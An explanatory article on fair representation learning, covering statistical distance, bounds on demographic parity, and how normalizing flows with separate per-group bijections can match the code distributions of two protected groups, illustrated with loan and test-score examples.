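# Fair representations from bijective encoders: matching the latent distributions of two protected groups

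## What are fair representations, and what is a bijective encoder?

A fair representation is a re-encoding of data about people that hides each person's protected group, such as sex, race or age band, while preserving as much as possible of the data's other predictive information. The idea comes from machine learning, where a model trained on past loans, insurance claims or admissions can carry past discrimination into new decisions. A bijective encoder is one tool for producing such representations. It is a function that gives every input its own code and that its owner can reverse to recover each input exactly.

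### A lender and the users of its data

Suppose a lender has a record of each past applicant's features X (income, debts, years in the current job, postcode), protected attribute A (a group label of 0 or 1), and outcome Y (1 if the applicant repaid, 0 if not). Other parties want to learn from these records, such as the team that sets credit limits or a partner that sells insurance. The lender passes each applicant's features through an encoder and gives them only the output Z, called the code or latent representation. The lender is the data owner, and anyone who trains a predictor on the codes is a data consumer.

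The data owner does not control what consumers want, so Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, suggest guarding against two kinds of consumer. An indifferent consumer cares only about accurate predictions and will use group membership whenever that helps, while an adversarial consumer sets out to discriminate. Balunović (2022), in *Encoding Sensitive Data with Guarantees*, describes a case within a single company, where several teams build models from the same data and may disagree about what fairness means or lack the expertise to enforce it. If the company encodes the data once, at the source, the teams don't each have to solve the problem.

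Deleting the column that holds A is not enough, because other features can together predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these "redundant encodings". A postcode can reveal race, and gaps in a job history can reveal sex, so the encoder has to change X itself.

How far should it go? The most demanding answer is latent parity, under which the codes follow the same distribution in both groups:

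P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) for every set S of codes.

If the codes of both groups have the same distribution, someone who sees only a code learns nothing about the person's group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, call this condition marginal representation invariance. They also describe a class-conditional version, which compares only people with the same outcome, so that repayers in one group match repayers in the other, and likewise for defaulters.

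### Criteria for decisions and scores

Latent parity is a condition on codes, whereas the better-known fairness criteria concern how a consumer's predictor treats people. The predictor usually computes a score R, such as an estimated chance of repayment, and turns it into a decision Ŷ, approving (Ŷ = 1) if R exceeds a threshold t and refusing otherwise. The standard textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Fairness and machine learning*, sorts the many proposed criteria into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency.

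To illustrate what each family measures, we can use made-up loan decisions and assume that the lender somehow knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 50 | 50 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 45 of 60 (75%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
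| Would repay, among the approved | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Would repay, among the refused | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The second row gives each group's base rate, πₐ = P(Y = 1 | A = a), which is the share of the group with the positive outcome. Here π0 = 0.6 and π1 = 0.4.

Demographic parity, the independence criterion for decisions, asks for equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

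The invented lender satisfies demographic parity because it approves 50% of each group. The criterion is attractive because anyone can check it from the decisions alone, without waiting years to see who repays. The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' approval rates. The "80% rule" in the legal literature, which Hardt and his co-authors also discuss, uses the ratio of the two rates.

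Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares people whose outcomes are the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 1 the formula equates the true-positive rates, and with y = 0 the false-positive rates. The lender fails both conditions (75% against 87.5%, and 12.5% against 25%). A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, so a lender can move towards fairness by predicting better, which is much of the criterion's appeal. Requiring only the y = 1 condition gives equal opportunity, which means that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. The version for scores, called separation, requires R to be independent of A given Y.

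Sufficiency turns the conditioning around. It starts from the score and asks about the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) for every score r.

A given score then means the same chance of repayment for everyone who has it, so a loan officer can interpret it without knowing the person's group. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto call this condition predictive rate parity. Calibration within groups is stricter because the shared chance must equal the score: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r. Of 100 people with a score of 0.7, about 70 repay. For yes-or-no decisions, the corresponding check uses the last two rows of the table, and the lender fails it too. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) calls this check predictive value parity and treats it as a weaker version of calibration. When base rates differ, no score can satisfy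 independence, separation and sufficiency at once.

### Statistical distance

Trained encoders seldom reach exact latent parity, so the data owner needs a number for how far the two groups' codes still differ. The usual choice is the statistical distance Δ, also known as total variation distance. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event:

Δ = sup over S of | P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) − P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) |.

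The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound, which in practice can be read as a maximum. Δ is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. Madras and colleagues phrase the definition in terms of tests, where a test is any function that outputs 0 or 1 for each code. A test's discrepancy is the difference between its average outputs in the two groups, and Δ is the highest discrepancy that any test attains. Approving or refusing a loan based on Z is a test in this sense, which is why a data owner should care about Δ in particular.

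Searching through every possible set S sounds hopeless, but the best set has a simple description. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, prove that it consists of the codes that are at least as likely in group 1 as in group 0. A second formula for Δ follows. Both distributions sum to 1, so whatever probability group 1 has in excess on some codes, group 0 must have in excess on the others. The two excesses are equal, and each is half of the total absolute difference:

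Δ = ½ Σ | P(Z = z | A = 0) − P(Z = z | A = 1) |, where the sum is over all codes z.

Suppose there are only three codes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in group 1. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which sum to 0.4, and half of that is Δ = 0.2. The first formula gives the same value, because the set containing only the third code has probability 0.2 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, and no other set has a larger difference. For continuous codes, an integral over probability densities replaces the sum, and evaluating it requires the density of Z in each group.

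### Invertible maps and the change-of-variables formula

A map is invertible, or bijective, if every output comes from exactly one input. Tripling a number is invertible, but squaring is not if negative numbers are allowed, because 3 and −3 both give 9.

An invertible map changes a density where it stretches or compresses intervals. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 20 and 40 thousand, so the density is 1/20 per thousand across that range. If we encode each income x as z = 3x, the codes are spread evenly between 60 and 120. The same people now occupy a range three times as long, so the density drops to 1/60. Each small interval of incomes maps to an interval of codes containing the same people, so its probability stays the same and the density changes only because the interval's length does.

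For an invertible and differentiable map z = f(x) in one dimension, the change-of-variables formula expresses the same bookkeeping:

p_Z(z) = p_X(f⁻¹(z)) · | df⁻¹(z)/dz |.

The density of a code is the density of the one input that produced it, corrected for how much the encoder stretches the space around that input. In the example, f⁻¹(z) = z/3 has derivative 1/3, so the code's density is 1/20 × 1/3 = 1/60. A curved map stretches some regions more than others, so its derivative varies from place to place.

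With many features, the derivative becomes the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives. The absolute value of its determinant measures how much the map expands or shrinks a small volume around a point, as Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*. Purely categorical features need no such correction, because an invertible map on a finite list of possible records only relabels them, so each code has the same probability as its record.

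### Stacking maps into a flow

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network built as a chain of simple maps, each with an inverse and a determinant that a computer can work out cheaply. Chaining keeps both properties. To invert the whole, one inverts the steps in reverse order, and the volume factors multiply, so their logarithms add up:

log p_Z(z) = log p_X(x) − Σ log | det Jᵢ |,

where x is the input behind the code z and Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the i-th step.

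A common kind of step is the coupling layer. With two features, income x₁ and debt x₂, the layer leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where s and t are ordinary neural networks. Since x₁ is unchanged, we can easily recover the original x₂ by recomputing s(x₁) and t(x₁), subtracting t(x₁) and dividing by exp(s(x₁)). Neither s nor t has to be invertible, so they can be as complicated as the designer likes. The volume factor is exp(s(x₁)). The next layer swaps the roles of the two features, and a chain of several layers can reshape the data in complicated ways.

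Papamakarios and colleagues show that flows can in principle turn any well-behaved distribution into any other. They prove this by constructing the map, which in one dimension amounts to ranking. For example, if we replace each income with the share of people who earn no more than that, the results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. Applying this map for one distribution and then the inverse of the map for another turns the first distribution into the second. In several dimensions, the construction ranks one feature at a time, given the features before it.

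The word "flow" refers to the path that data points take through the chain. "Normalizing" refers to the direction in which the chain turns complicated data into a simple prescribed distribution, often the normal (Gaussian) distribution. A fair encoder only has to map both groups to the same distribution, which need not be Gaussian.

### From prototypes to flows

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first learned fair representations. In an earlier proposal by Cynthia Dwork and others, an impartial party encoded people before vendors built classifiers on the result, but the proposal assumed a measure of how similar any two people are and had no procedure for people outside the original data. Zemel and colleagues' model learns the encoding from examples. It assigns each person probabilistically to a small set of prototypes, which are typical points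 in the feature space, with higher probability for nearer prototypes. Training balances three terms: how well the prototypes reconstruct the features, how well they predict the outcome, and how much the two groups differ in their average probability of being assigned to each prototype. The last term is a sum of absolute differences and equals exactly twice Δ.

Neural networks replaced the prototypes in two 2015 papers. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos et al., 2015) used a variational autoencoder, in which one network maps an input to a probability distribution over codes and a second rebuilds the input from a code. The second network also receives A directly, which reduces the need for the code to contain it, and a penalty on the difference between the groups' code distributions discourages any remaining dependence on A. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and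 Storkey, 2015) instead trained the encoder against an adversary, a second network trained to predict A from the code. Madras et al. (2018) extended the adversarial approach with a separate objective for each of demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity.

Normalizing flows had been developing separately. A survey, *Normalizing Flows* (2019), traces the framework to a 2010 paper by Tabak and Vanden-Eijnden and credits its popularity to two 2015 papers, one of them Rezende and Mohamed's *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*. Invertible networks had reached fairness research by 2020. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) splits the code of an invertible network into a part that absorbs the protected attribute and a part that should be free of it. Setting the first part to zero and running the network backwards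 gives a cleaned version of the original input, such as a photograph of a face, which a human auditor can inspect. *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022) chains two flows, one trained on everybody and one on a single "pivot" group. Running a person's data forwards through the first flow and backwards through the second maps it into the pivot group's feature space.

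Fair Normalizing Flows, which Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, is the method that most directly combines flows with a guarantee. It gives each group its own flow, f₀ or f₁, and trains both flows to bring the two groups' distributions of codes close together. Parikh and colleagues ran its version for categorical data in their 2026 experiments.

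Balunović and colleagues wanted the encoder to be invertible because an ordinary network can map many inputs to the same code. The density of Z at that code then depends on all of those inputs, so it is intractable to compute. With a bijective encoder, each code comes from only one input per group, and the change-of-variables formula gives both groups' densities at that code if the data owner knows or can estimate the densities of X.

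## How does matching latent distributions differ from demographic parity on decisions?

Demographic parity applies to one decision rule, whereas latent parity applies to the codes that data consumers use to build all their rules. A lender can approve both groups at the same rate and still hold codes that would let another team heavily favour one group. The statistical distance Δ between the two groups' codes measures how much a rule built on those codes can favour one group.

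### Three levels of parity

The mildest demand concerns one decision at one threshold. The lender approves everyone whose score R exceeds t, and the approval rates of the two groups match. If the lender later raises t, they may stop matching. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, therefore ask for the whole distribution of scores to match:

P(R > t | A = 0) = P(R > t | A = 1) for every threshold t.

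A score satisfies strong demographic parity when it has the same distribution in both groups. A lender using such a score can raise or lower its approval cutoff and keep approval rates equal. Latent parity is stricter because it requires the codes themselves to have the same distribution in both groups, before any score is computed.

Latent parity implies strong demographic parity. Suppose a consumer computes a score R = h(Z). The people who score above t are those whose code lies in the set {z : h(z) > t}. Under latent parity, every set of codes has the same probability in both groups, so members of both groups are equally likely to score above t, for any h and t. Strong demographic parity covers every threshold, including the one the lender uses today. Parikh and colleagues prove the same implication, on the condition that neither h nor the threshold depends on A.

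None of this works in reverse, and an encoder with only four codes is enough to show it.

### An example with four codes

Suppose the codes run from 1 to 4 and have these probabilities:

| Code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Group 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A lender who uses the code as a score and approves codes 3 and 4 selects half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. If the lender later approves only code 4, it selects 40% of group 0 and 10% of group 1. So parity at one threshold does not guarantee strong demographic parity.

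Suppose the lender now uses a coarser score, 0.3 for codes 1 and 2 and 0.7 for codes 3 and 4. Each score has probability 0.5 in both groups, so strong demographic parity holds, and the lender selects equal shares of the two groups at any threshold. But the distributions of codes still differ between the groups as much as before. A second consumer who selects codes 1 and 4 takes 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. The consumer could do this without hostile intent. If people with codes 1 and 4 are the most likely buyers of some insurance policy, an accurate sales model will pick them.

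No selection rule on these codes has a gap larger than 0.6. The absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities is 0.3 for each of the four codes, and half the sum of these differences is Δ = 0.6. There are 16 possible rules, including selecting nobody and selecting everybody. Six have no gap, eight have a gap of 0.3, and two have a gap of 0.6 (selecting codes 1 and 4, or codes 2 and 3).

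### Why Δ is the largest possible gap

The worst rule's demographic parity gap equals Δ because, for any encoder, Δ is the largest gap that any classifier using only Z can have.

To prove this, let g be a classifier and let S be the set of codes it selects. Its gap is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of S. Δ is defined as the supremum of that difference over all sets of codes, so no classifier has a gap larger than Δ. Balunović and colleagues proved that the set of codes at least as likely in group 1 as in group 0 maximizes the difference, so the classifier that selects exactly those codes has a gap of Δ.

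Could a consumer get a larger gap by adding a lottery? Suppose the rule selects a person with code z with probability g(z). Writing pₐ(z) for the probability of code z in group a, the gap is

| Σ g(z) · (p₀(z) − p₁(z)) |.

The sum is largest when g(z) is 1 wherever p₀(z) exceeds p₁(z) and 0 elsewhere. This rule is deterministic and has a gap of Δ. The same argument applies with the opposite sign, so randomizing decisions can't produce a gap larger than Δ. The same calculation shows that, for any score between 0 and 1, the groups' average scores differ by at most Δ.

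For a score computed from Z, the three levels of parity now line up as numbers:

gap at one threshold ≤ largest gap at any threshold ≤ Δ.

If the score is the code itself and codes 3 and 4 are approved, the example gives 0 ≤ 0.3 ≤ 0.6. With the coarser score, it gives 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0.6.

In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) call an encoder ε-fair if no downstream model, on any task, has a demographic parity gap above ε. By the result above, the largest such gap equals the total variation distance Δ, so an encoder is ε-fair exactly when Δ ≤ ε. They still reject total variation distance as a tool because they know of no function relating it to demographic parity. The actual difficulty is that, for most encoders, Δ is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

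Other measures of dependence give looser bounds. Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, bound the gap through mutual information, which measures how much a code reduces uncertainty about the group. Luo and colleagues calculated how loose this bound is in one published case. Codes with a mutual information of about 0.035 had a gap of about 0.15, but the bound guarantees a gap that small only if the mutual information is below 0.0025, about a fourteenth of the level that achieved it.

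### The best adversary

Madras and colleagues reach the bound by a different route, through an adversary h that guesses A from Z. They give the adversary the objective

L(h) = P(h(Z) = 0 | A = 0) + P(h(Z) = 1 | A = 1) − 1,

which adds the share of each group that the adversary identifies correctly and subtracts 1. Guessing at random gives 0, and perfect identification gives 1. Their theorem is that the best adversary's L is at least as large as the demographic parity gap of any classifier g on Z.

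To prove it, suppose g selects group 0 more often. Let the adversary guess "group 0" whenever g selects someone and "group 1" whenever g refuses. Then

L(h) = P(g = 1 | A = 0) + P(g = 0 | A = 1) − 1 = P(g = 1 | A = 0) − P(g = 1 | A = 1),

which is the gap of g. If g favours group 1, the adversary reverses its guesses. The best adversary does at least as well as this one, so its L is at least the gap. In other words, anyone who sees the decisions of an unequal rule can use them to guess group membership better than chance. The argument also runs the other way, because an adversary's guesses are themselves a selection rule, so the best L is exactly Δ.

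People usually report an adversary's success as balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares:

BA(h) = ½ · [P(h(Z) = 0 | A = 0) + P(h(Z) = 1 | A = 1)] = (1 + L(h)) / 2.

Since the best L is Δ, the best balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. In the four-code example this is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. An adversary achieves this by guessing group 0 for codes 1 and 4 and group 1 for codes 2 and 3, which classifies 80% of each group correctly.

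*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses the formula in the opposite direction. If the best adversary has balanced accuracy BA*, no classifier's gap exceeds 2 · BA* − 1, so a BA* of 55% caps every gap at 10 percentage points. This cap requires the accuracy of the best possible adversary, so a data owner who tries five adversaries and gets 55% from the strongest has shown only that Δ is at least 0.1.

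The adversary's input also matters. In the proof, the adversary needed only the decisions of g, and Madras and colleagues observe that training an encoder against such an adversary penalises only the gap of that one classifier. They tested the difference on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (under or over 70) as the protected attribute. After training the encoders, they reused the codes to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. Encoders trained against an adversary that received the codes reduced equalized-odds gaps by about 20% on average, compared with models trained on the raw data. Encoders trained against an adversary that received only decisions and outcomes performed much worse, with results close to those of an ordinary network trained with a fairness penalty.

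### Unequal group sizes and rare selections

Plain accuracy, the share of all people whose group the adversary guesses correctly, equals balanced accuracy when the groups are the same size but can mislead when they are not. Suppose group 0 makes up 90% of the population in the four-code example. An adversary who ignores the codes and always guesses group 0 is right 90% of the time, while the adversary who reads them is right only 80% of the time. No adversary can do better than 90%, so judged by plain accuracy, the codes appear to contain no information about group. Yet a consumer can use them to select 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Balunović and colleagues present (1 + Δ)/2 as a limit on an adversary's accuracy without qualification, but when the groups differ in size, the limit holds only for balanced accuracy.

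The distinction affects training as well as reporting. Madras and colleagues construct a case with a single-bit code and these shares of the whole population:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

An adversary trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, learns that a person with Z = 1 belongs to group 1 with probability 2/5. That is below one half, so it guesses group 0 for everyone and detects no difference between the groups. But Z = 1 for 40% of group 1 and for only about 3% of group 0, so Δ is about 0.37. An encoder trained to fool this adversary would have little reason to close that gap. Their remedy is to average the adversary's errors within each group before adding them up. Luo and colleagues get the same effect from the identity

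gap = | Cov(Ŷ, A) | / Var(A),

in which dividing by the variance of A cancels the influence of group size.

When selection is rare, a small Δ can also allow a large ratio between the groups' selection rates. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, connected the predictability of the group with the 80% rule from US employment law, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. If the less favoured group has selection rate β, the rule fails once the other group's rate exceeds β/0.8 = 1.25β, which means a gap of more than β/4. A lender who approves 40% of the less favoured group breaks the rule if the gap exceeds 10 percentage points, but an employer who hires 4% breaks it if the gap exceeds 1 point. With Δ = 0.05, the lender complies with the rule, but the employer might not, because the bound allows hiring rates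 of 4% and 9%. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

### What the stronger demand buys

Latent parity lets the data owner release codes without trusting whoever receives them. A consumer may know everyone's group during training and may deliberately search for the most discriminatory rule. As long as the finished rule takes only Z as input, its gap cannot exceed Δ. (The promise concerns selection rates only, and error rates can still differ.)

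In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) add a regulator to this arrangement, and the data owner gives the regulator guarantees about fairness. In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) argue that a contract requiring the consumer to be fair is likely to be incomplete, because it cannot spell out instructions for everything a data processor might do. Feldman and colleagues' method for repairing data assumes that the decision-maker acts in good faith and does not secretly use the protected attribute.

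A regulator could instead audit decisions without changing the codes, but the audit can miss differences between the groups. In the four-code example, selecting codes 1 and 2, codes 3 and 4, codes 1 and 3, or codes 2 and 4 gives equal rates in both groups, so an auditor who tested only those four rules would find nothing. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a general version. For any finite list of checks, each comparing the average of some quantity in the two groups, there are groups that differ but pass every check. The paper represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each check measures the arrow's length along one direction. If the arrow is perpendicular to every direction on the list, all the checks pass, but some further check would fail. Even an infinite list may not be enough. Checking approval rates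 at every threshold shows whether the score has the same distribution in both groups, but not whether the features behind it do.

This should not worry an auditor much when the number of codes is limited, because comparing the groups' rates for each code is a complete check. The theorem matters for features with infinitely many possible values, though well-chosen checks can still cover much of the difference between the groups. When Matsui Smola and Smola applied the best possible checks to COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, the unchecked difference was too small to measure after two checks. An auditor who picks checks by convention has no assurance of a similar result. Latent parity removes the need to choose checks, because if the distributions match, any rule that does not use the group passes every comparison of selection rates.

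### When one decision is all that matters

A lender that makes one known decision and releases no data doesn't need to match the latent distributions. It can adjust the decision directly by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose it wants to approve a quarter of each group in the four-code example, starting from the highest codes. In group 0, it approves 62.5% of people with code 4, chosen by lottery. In group 1, it approves everyone with code 4 and 37.5% of those with code 3. The approval rate is then 25% in both groups, although Δ is still 0.6.

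Parity at every threshold is also possible without touching the features. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, study predictions of a number, such as income, and define demographic parity as a largest gap of zero over all thresholds. Under mild assumptions, they show that the most accurate predictor of this kind has a simple form:

1. Fit the best ordinary predictor for each group.
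2. Replace each person's prediction with their rank within their own group.
3. Convert ranks back into predictions using one scale for everybody.

The common scale that minimises squared error is the average of the two groups' own scales, weighted by group size. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the person at the 80th percentile has a predicted income of 50 thousand in group 0 and 40 thousand in group 1. Both people then receive a prediction of 45 thousand. Ranks are evenly spread in each group, so the final predictions have the same distribution in both groups. For some other measures of error, the common scale has no explicit formula, and Feng and colleagues estimate it from data.

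Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, argue that matching the whole distribution of predictions can reduce accuracy needlessly when only part of it leads to action. For example, a hospital that intensively monitors high-risk patients doesn't need to equalise predictions among people at low risk. They therefore require the distributions to match only above a chosen value α, with the same share of each group above it. Any cutoff at or above α then selects the same share of each group. This is stricter than parity at one threshold but weaker than strong demographic parity. In the simplest case, their optimal predictor averages the two groups' scales for the highest ranks and leaves any other prediction below α unchanged.

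These methods lose no more accuracy than latent parity, and may lose less, because they constrain only one predictor's output. However, they need A at prediction time, so whoever runs the predictor must know each person's group and be willing to apply the correction. The correction does not carry over to a second team's predictor built from the same features. This tradeoff seems reasonable for a single lender with one product, but it is unsuitable for a data owner with unknown customers, because the owner controls none of those customers' predictions.

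### Information from outside the code

The bound covers only functions of Z, and the easiest way to exceed it is to use A as well. Suppose the four codes are equally likely in both groups, so that Δ = 0. A consumer who knows each applicant's group can approve codes 2, 3 and 4 in group 0 but only code 4 in group 1, which gives approval rates of 75% and 25%. Separate thresholds, which corrected the lender's unequal decision, can therefore also make approval rates unequal even when the codes are matched.

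A consumer can also break the guarantee with a column that looks harmless. Suppose an insurer receives a one-bit code Z from the lender and adds a bit W from its own records, such as whether a customer pays monthly. The pairs have these probabilities:

| | Z = 0, W = 0 | Z = 0, W = 1 | Z = 1, W = 0 | Z = 1, W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Group 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

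Z is 1 for half of each group, so the lender can truthfully certify latent parity. W is also 1 for half of each group, so the insurer can truthfully say that its own column is unrelated to the protected attribute. But Z and W are equal for everyone in group 0 and different for everyone in group 1. If the insurer accepts only customers whose two bits are equal, it takes all of group 0 and none of group 1. Gupta and colleagues discuss this pattern, known as XOR, as a case of synergistic information, in which two variables together determine a third that neither gives any information about separately. Their guarantee therefore covers only decision rules that use the codes alone.

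Real columns will rarely fit together so neatly, and a general inequality shows what to look for:

Δ(Z, W) ≤ Δ(Z) + Σ P(Z = z | A = 0) · Δ(W | Z = z).

The left side is the worst gap for a consumer who has both Z and W. On the right, Δ(W | Z = z) is the distance between the two groups' distributions of W among people with code z. The inequality follows from turning group 0's distribution of pairs (Z, W) into group 1's in two steps. The first step replaces the distribution of W for each code with group 1's, and the second replaces the distribution of codes. Each step moves the distribution by at most the corresponding term on the right. In the insurer's case the terms are 0 and 1, so the bound allows the full gap of 1.

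The data owner therefore has to test whether W predicts the group among people who share a code, not whether W predicts it on its own, and that requires seeing W. If the insurer hands over the column beforehand, the lender can encode it together with the other features, and the new Δ covers both. Otherwise the owner can certify only rules that take Z alone, and only for a population like the one in which it measured Δ. The population matters because no useful encoding guarantees demographic parity for every possible population, as Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations*.

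## Why does each group need its own bijection, and what information survives?

Applying one invertible encoder to everybody cannot lower Δ, however complicated the encoder is, because the two groups' codes are exactly as far apart as their features were. Lowering Δ requires either a different encoder for each group or an encoder that gives the same code to people with different features.

### One shared bijection leaves Δ unchanged

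Suppose the owner encodes everyone with the same bijection f, so that Z = f(X), and take any set S of codes. A person's code lies in S exactly when the person's features lie in f⁻¹(S), the set of inputs that f sends into S. So for either group a,

P(Z ∈ S | A = a) = P(X ∈ f⁻¹(S) | A = a).

Every gap between the groups' codes is therefore also a gap between their features. The converse holds because f is invertible, so any set T of inputs equals f⁻¹(S) with S = f(T). The codes and the features have the same gaps, so the largest gap, Δ, is the same for both.

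The same conclusion holds for continuous features by the change-of-variables formula, which multiplies both groups' densities at each code by the same volume factor. This factor cancels when we integrate the difference. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this for the f-divergences, a family of distances that includes Δ.

As an example, suppose the only feature is a test score that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups. The average is 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, or N(0,1) and N(2,1) for short. The two densities cross at 1, so the best test for group membership is whether the score exceeds 1. About 84.1% of group 1 passes and about 15.9% of group 0, which gives Δ ≈ 0.683. A formula in *A note on the f-divergences between multivariate location-scale families* (2022) gives the same value:

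Δ = 1 − 2Q(d/2),

where d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Q(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution above t. Here d = 2 and Q(1) ≈ 0.159.

No shared bijection reduces Δ. If the owner replaces each score x with eˣ, the adversary moves the cutoff from 1 to e ≈ 2.72 and does just as well. If the owner subtracts the average of the whole population, the cutoff moves to 0 (for groups of equal size). A fifty-layer flow might move the cutoff somewhere harder to describe, but Δ would still be 0.683.

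If the owner subtracts 2 from every score in group 1 and leaves group 0 unchanged, both groups' codes follow N(0,1), and Δ = 0. The two maps are very simple, and they work because the encoder uses A to choose between them.

### When the encoder sees only the features

The owner may not know A for new applicants, or may not want to use it. An encoder that takes X alone can lower Δ only by merging records, which means giving different records the same code. Ideally, it would merge only records from different groups, which is possible when the features reveal the group. If group 1's average score were 20 instead of 2, the encoder could subtract 20 from every score above 10 and almost never change the score of someone in the other group.

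The same trick works less well when the group averages are 0 and 2. If the encoder subtracts 2 from every score above 1, it wrongly shifts about 16% of the group averaging 0 and fails to shift about 16% of the group averaging 2. The densities then give Δ ≈ 0.27, which is much better than 0.683 but far from zero.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) analyses this problem for text embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent texts. The method fits a separate map for each group and uses a predictor of the group to choose which to apply. Saillenfest shows that when the groups overlap, the predictor's mistakes prevent the codes from matching exactly. The remaining difference can be hard to detect. On two synthetic datasets, a neural network guessed the group with 94% and 81% accuracy before encoding and no better than chance after 20 rounds of matching, though this gives only a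 lower bound on Δ.

### Three designs

Fair Normalizing Flows uses A directly by giving each group its own flow. In the test-score example, f₀(x) = x and f₁(x) = x − 2. The flows need not merge two people from the same group, but the owner must know the group of everyone it encodes, including each new applicant.

The pivot-group design of Cerrato and colleagues avoids this requirement by sending everybody through the same two flows. If f_all maps the whole population to a standard normal distribution and f_p does the same for the pivot group, the code is

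z = f_p⁻¹(f_all(x)).

The code has the same format as the original features, so an analyst can see how far the encoder moved each feature. But the formula applies one bijection to both groups, so it can't change Δ. We can check this with the test scores, with equal-sized groups and group 0 as the pivot. Group 0 already follows N(0,1), so f_p leaves its scores unchanged. The other flow sends a score of 1, the median of the whole population, to 0. The whole population's codes now follow the pivot group's distribution exactly, but 84% of group 1 has a positive code, compared with 16% of group 0.

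Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that a bijection "cannot remove information about s", the protected attribute, but find that it can obscure that information. They trained three standard classifiers to predict race from the COMPAS data and measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC fell from 0.58–0.60 on the original features to 0.55–0.57 on the codes. An exact bijection leaves the best adversary as strong as before, so the drop shows only that the codes were harder for these classifiers to use.

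Giving the other group its own flow into the pivot group's space would map group 1's scores to x − 2 and bring Δ to zero. In *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022) mention a similar method from domain adaptation, which carries a model over from one data source to another. That method requires knowing each record's source, but they assume that the protected attribute is unavailable when the model is in use. They instead keep f_all and set one component of its output to a constant before applying f_p⁻¹. An extra training term encourages the flow to put group information into that component. The resulting encoder is no longer a bijection, so Δ can fall, but other information can also be lost. On two overlapping clouds of points, the encoder squeezed both clouds onto something close to a line.

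Null-sampling, the method of Kehrenberg and colleagues, uses the same kind of deletion. It sets to zero z_b, the part of the network's output that absorbs the protected attribute. During training, an adversary is trained to predict the group from the rest of the output, which pushes information about the group into z_b. The network takes only x as input, so it doesn't require a new applicant's group.

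The network is a bijection, but the full procedure is not, because people who differ only in z_b receive the same code. Suppose an applicant has a test score distributed as before and a second feature, unrelated to both score and group. Either blanking the score or subtracting 2 from group 1's scores brings Δ to zero, but only the subtraction preserves who scored well within each group. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore recommend making z_b as small as possible while keeping it large enough to hold all the information about the group. Even so, when they removed gender from photographs of celebrities, the skin tone of some faces also changed, because gender and skin tone were correlated in the data.

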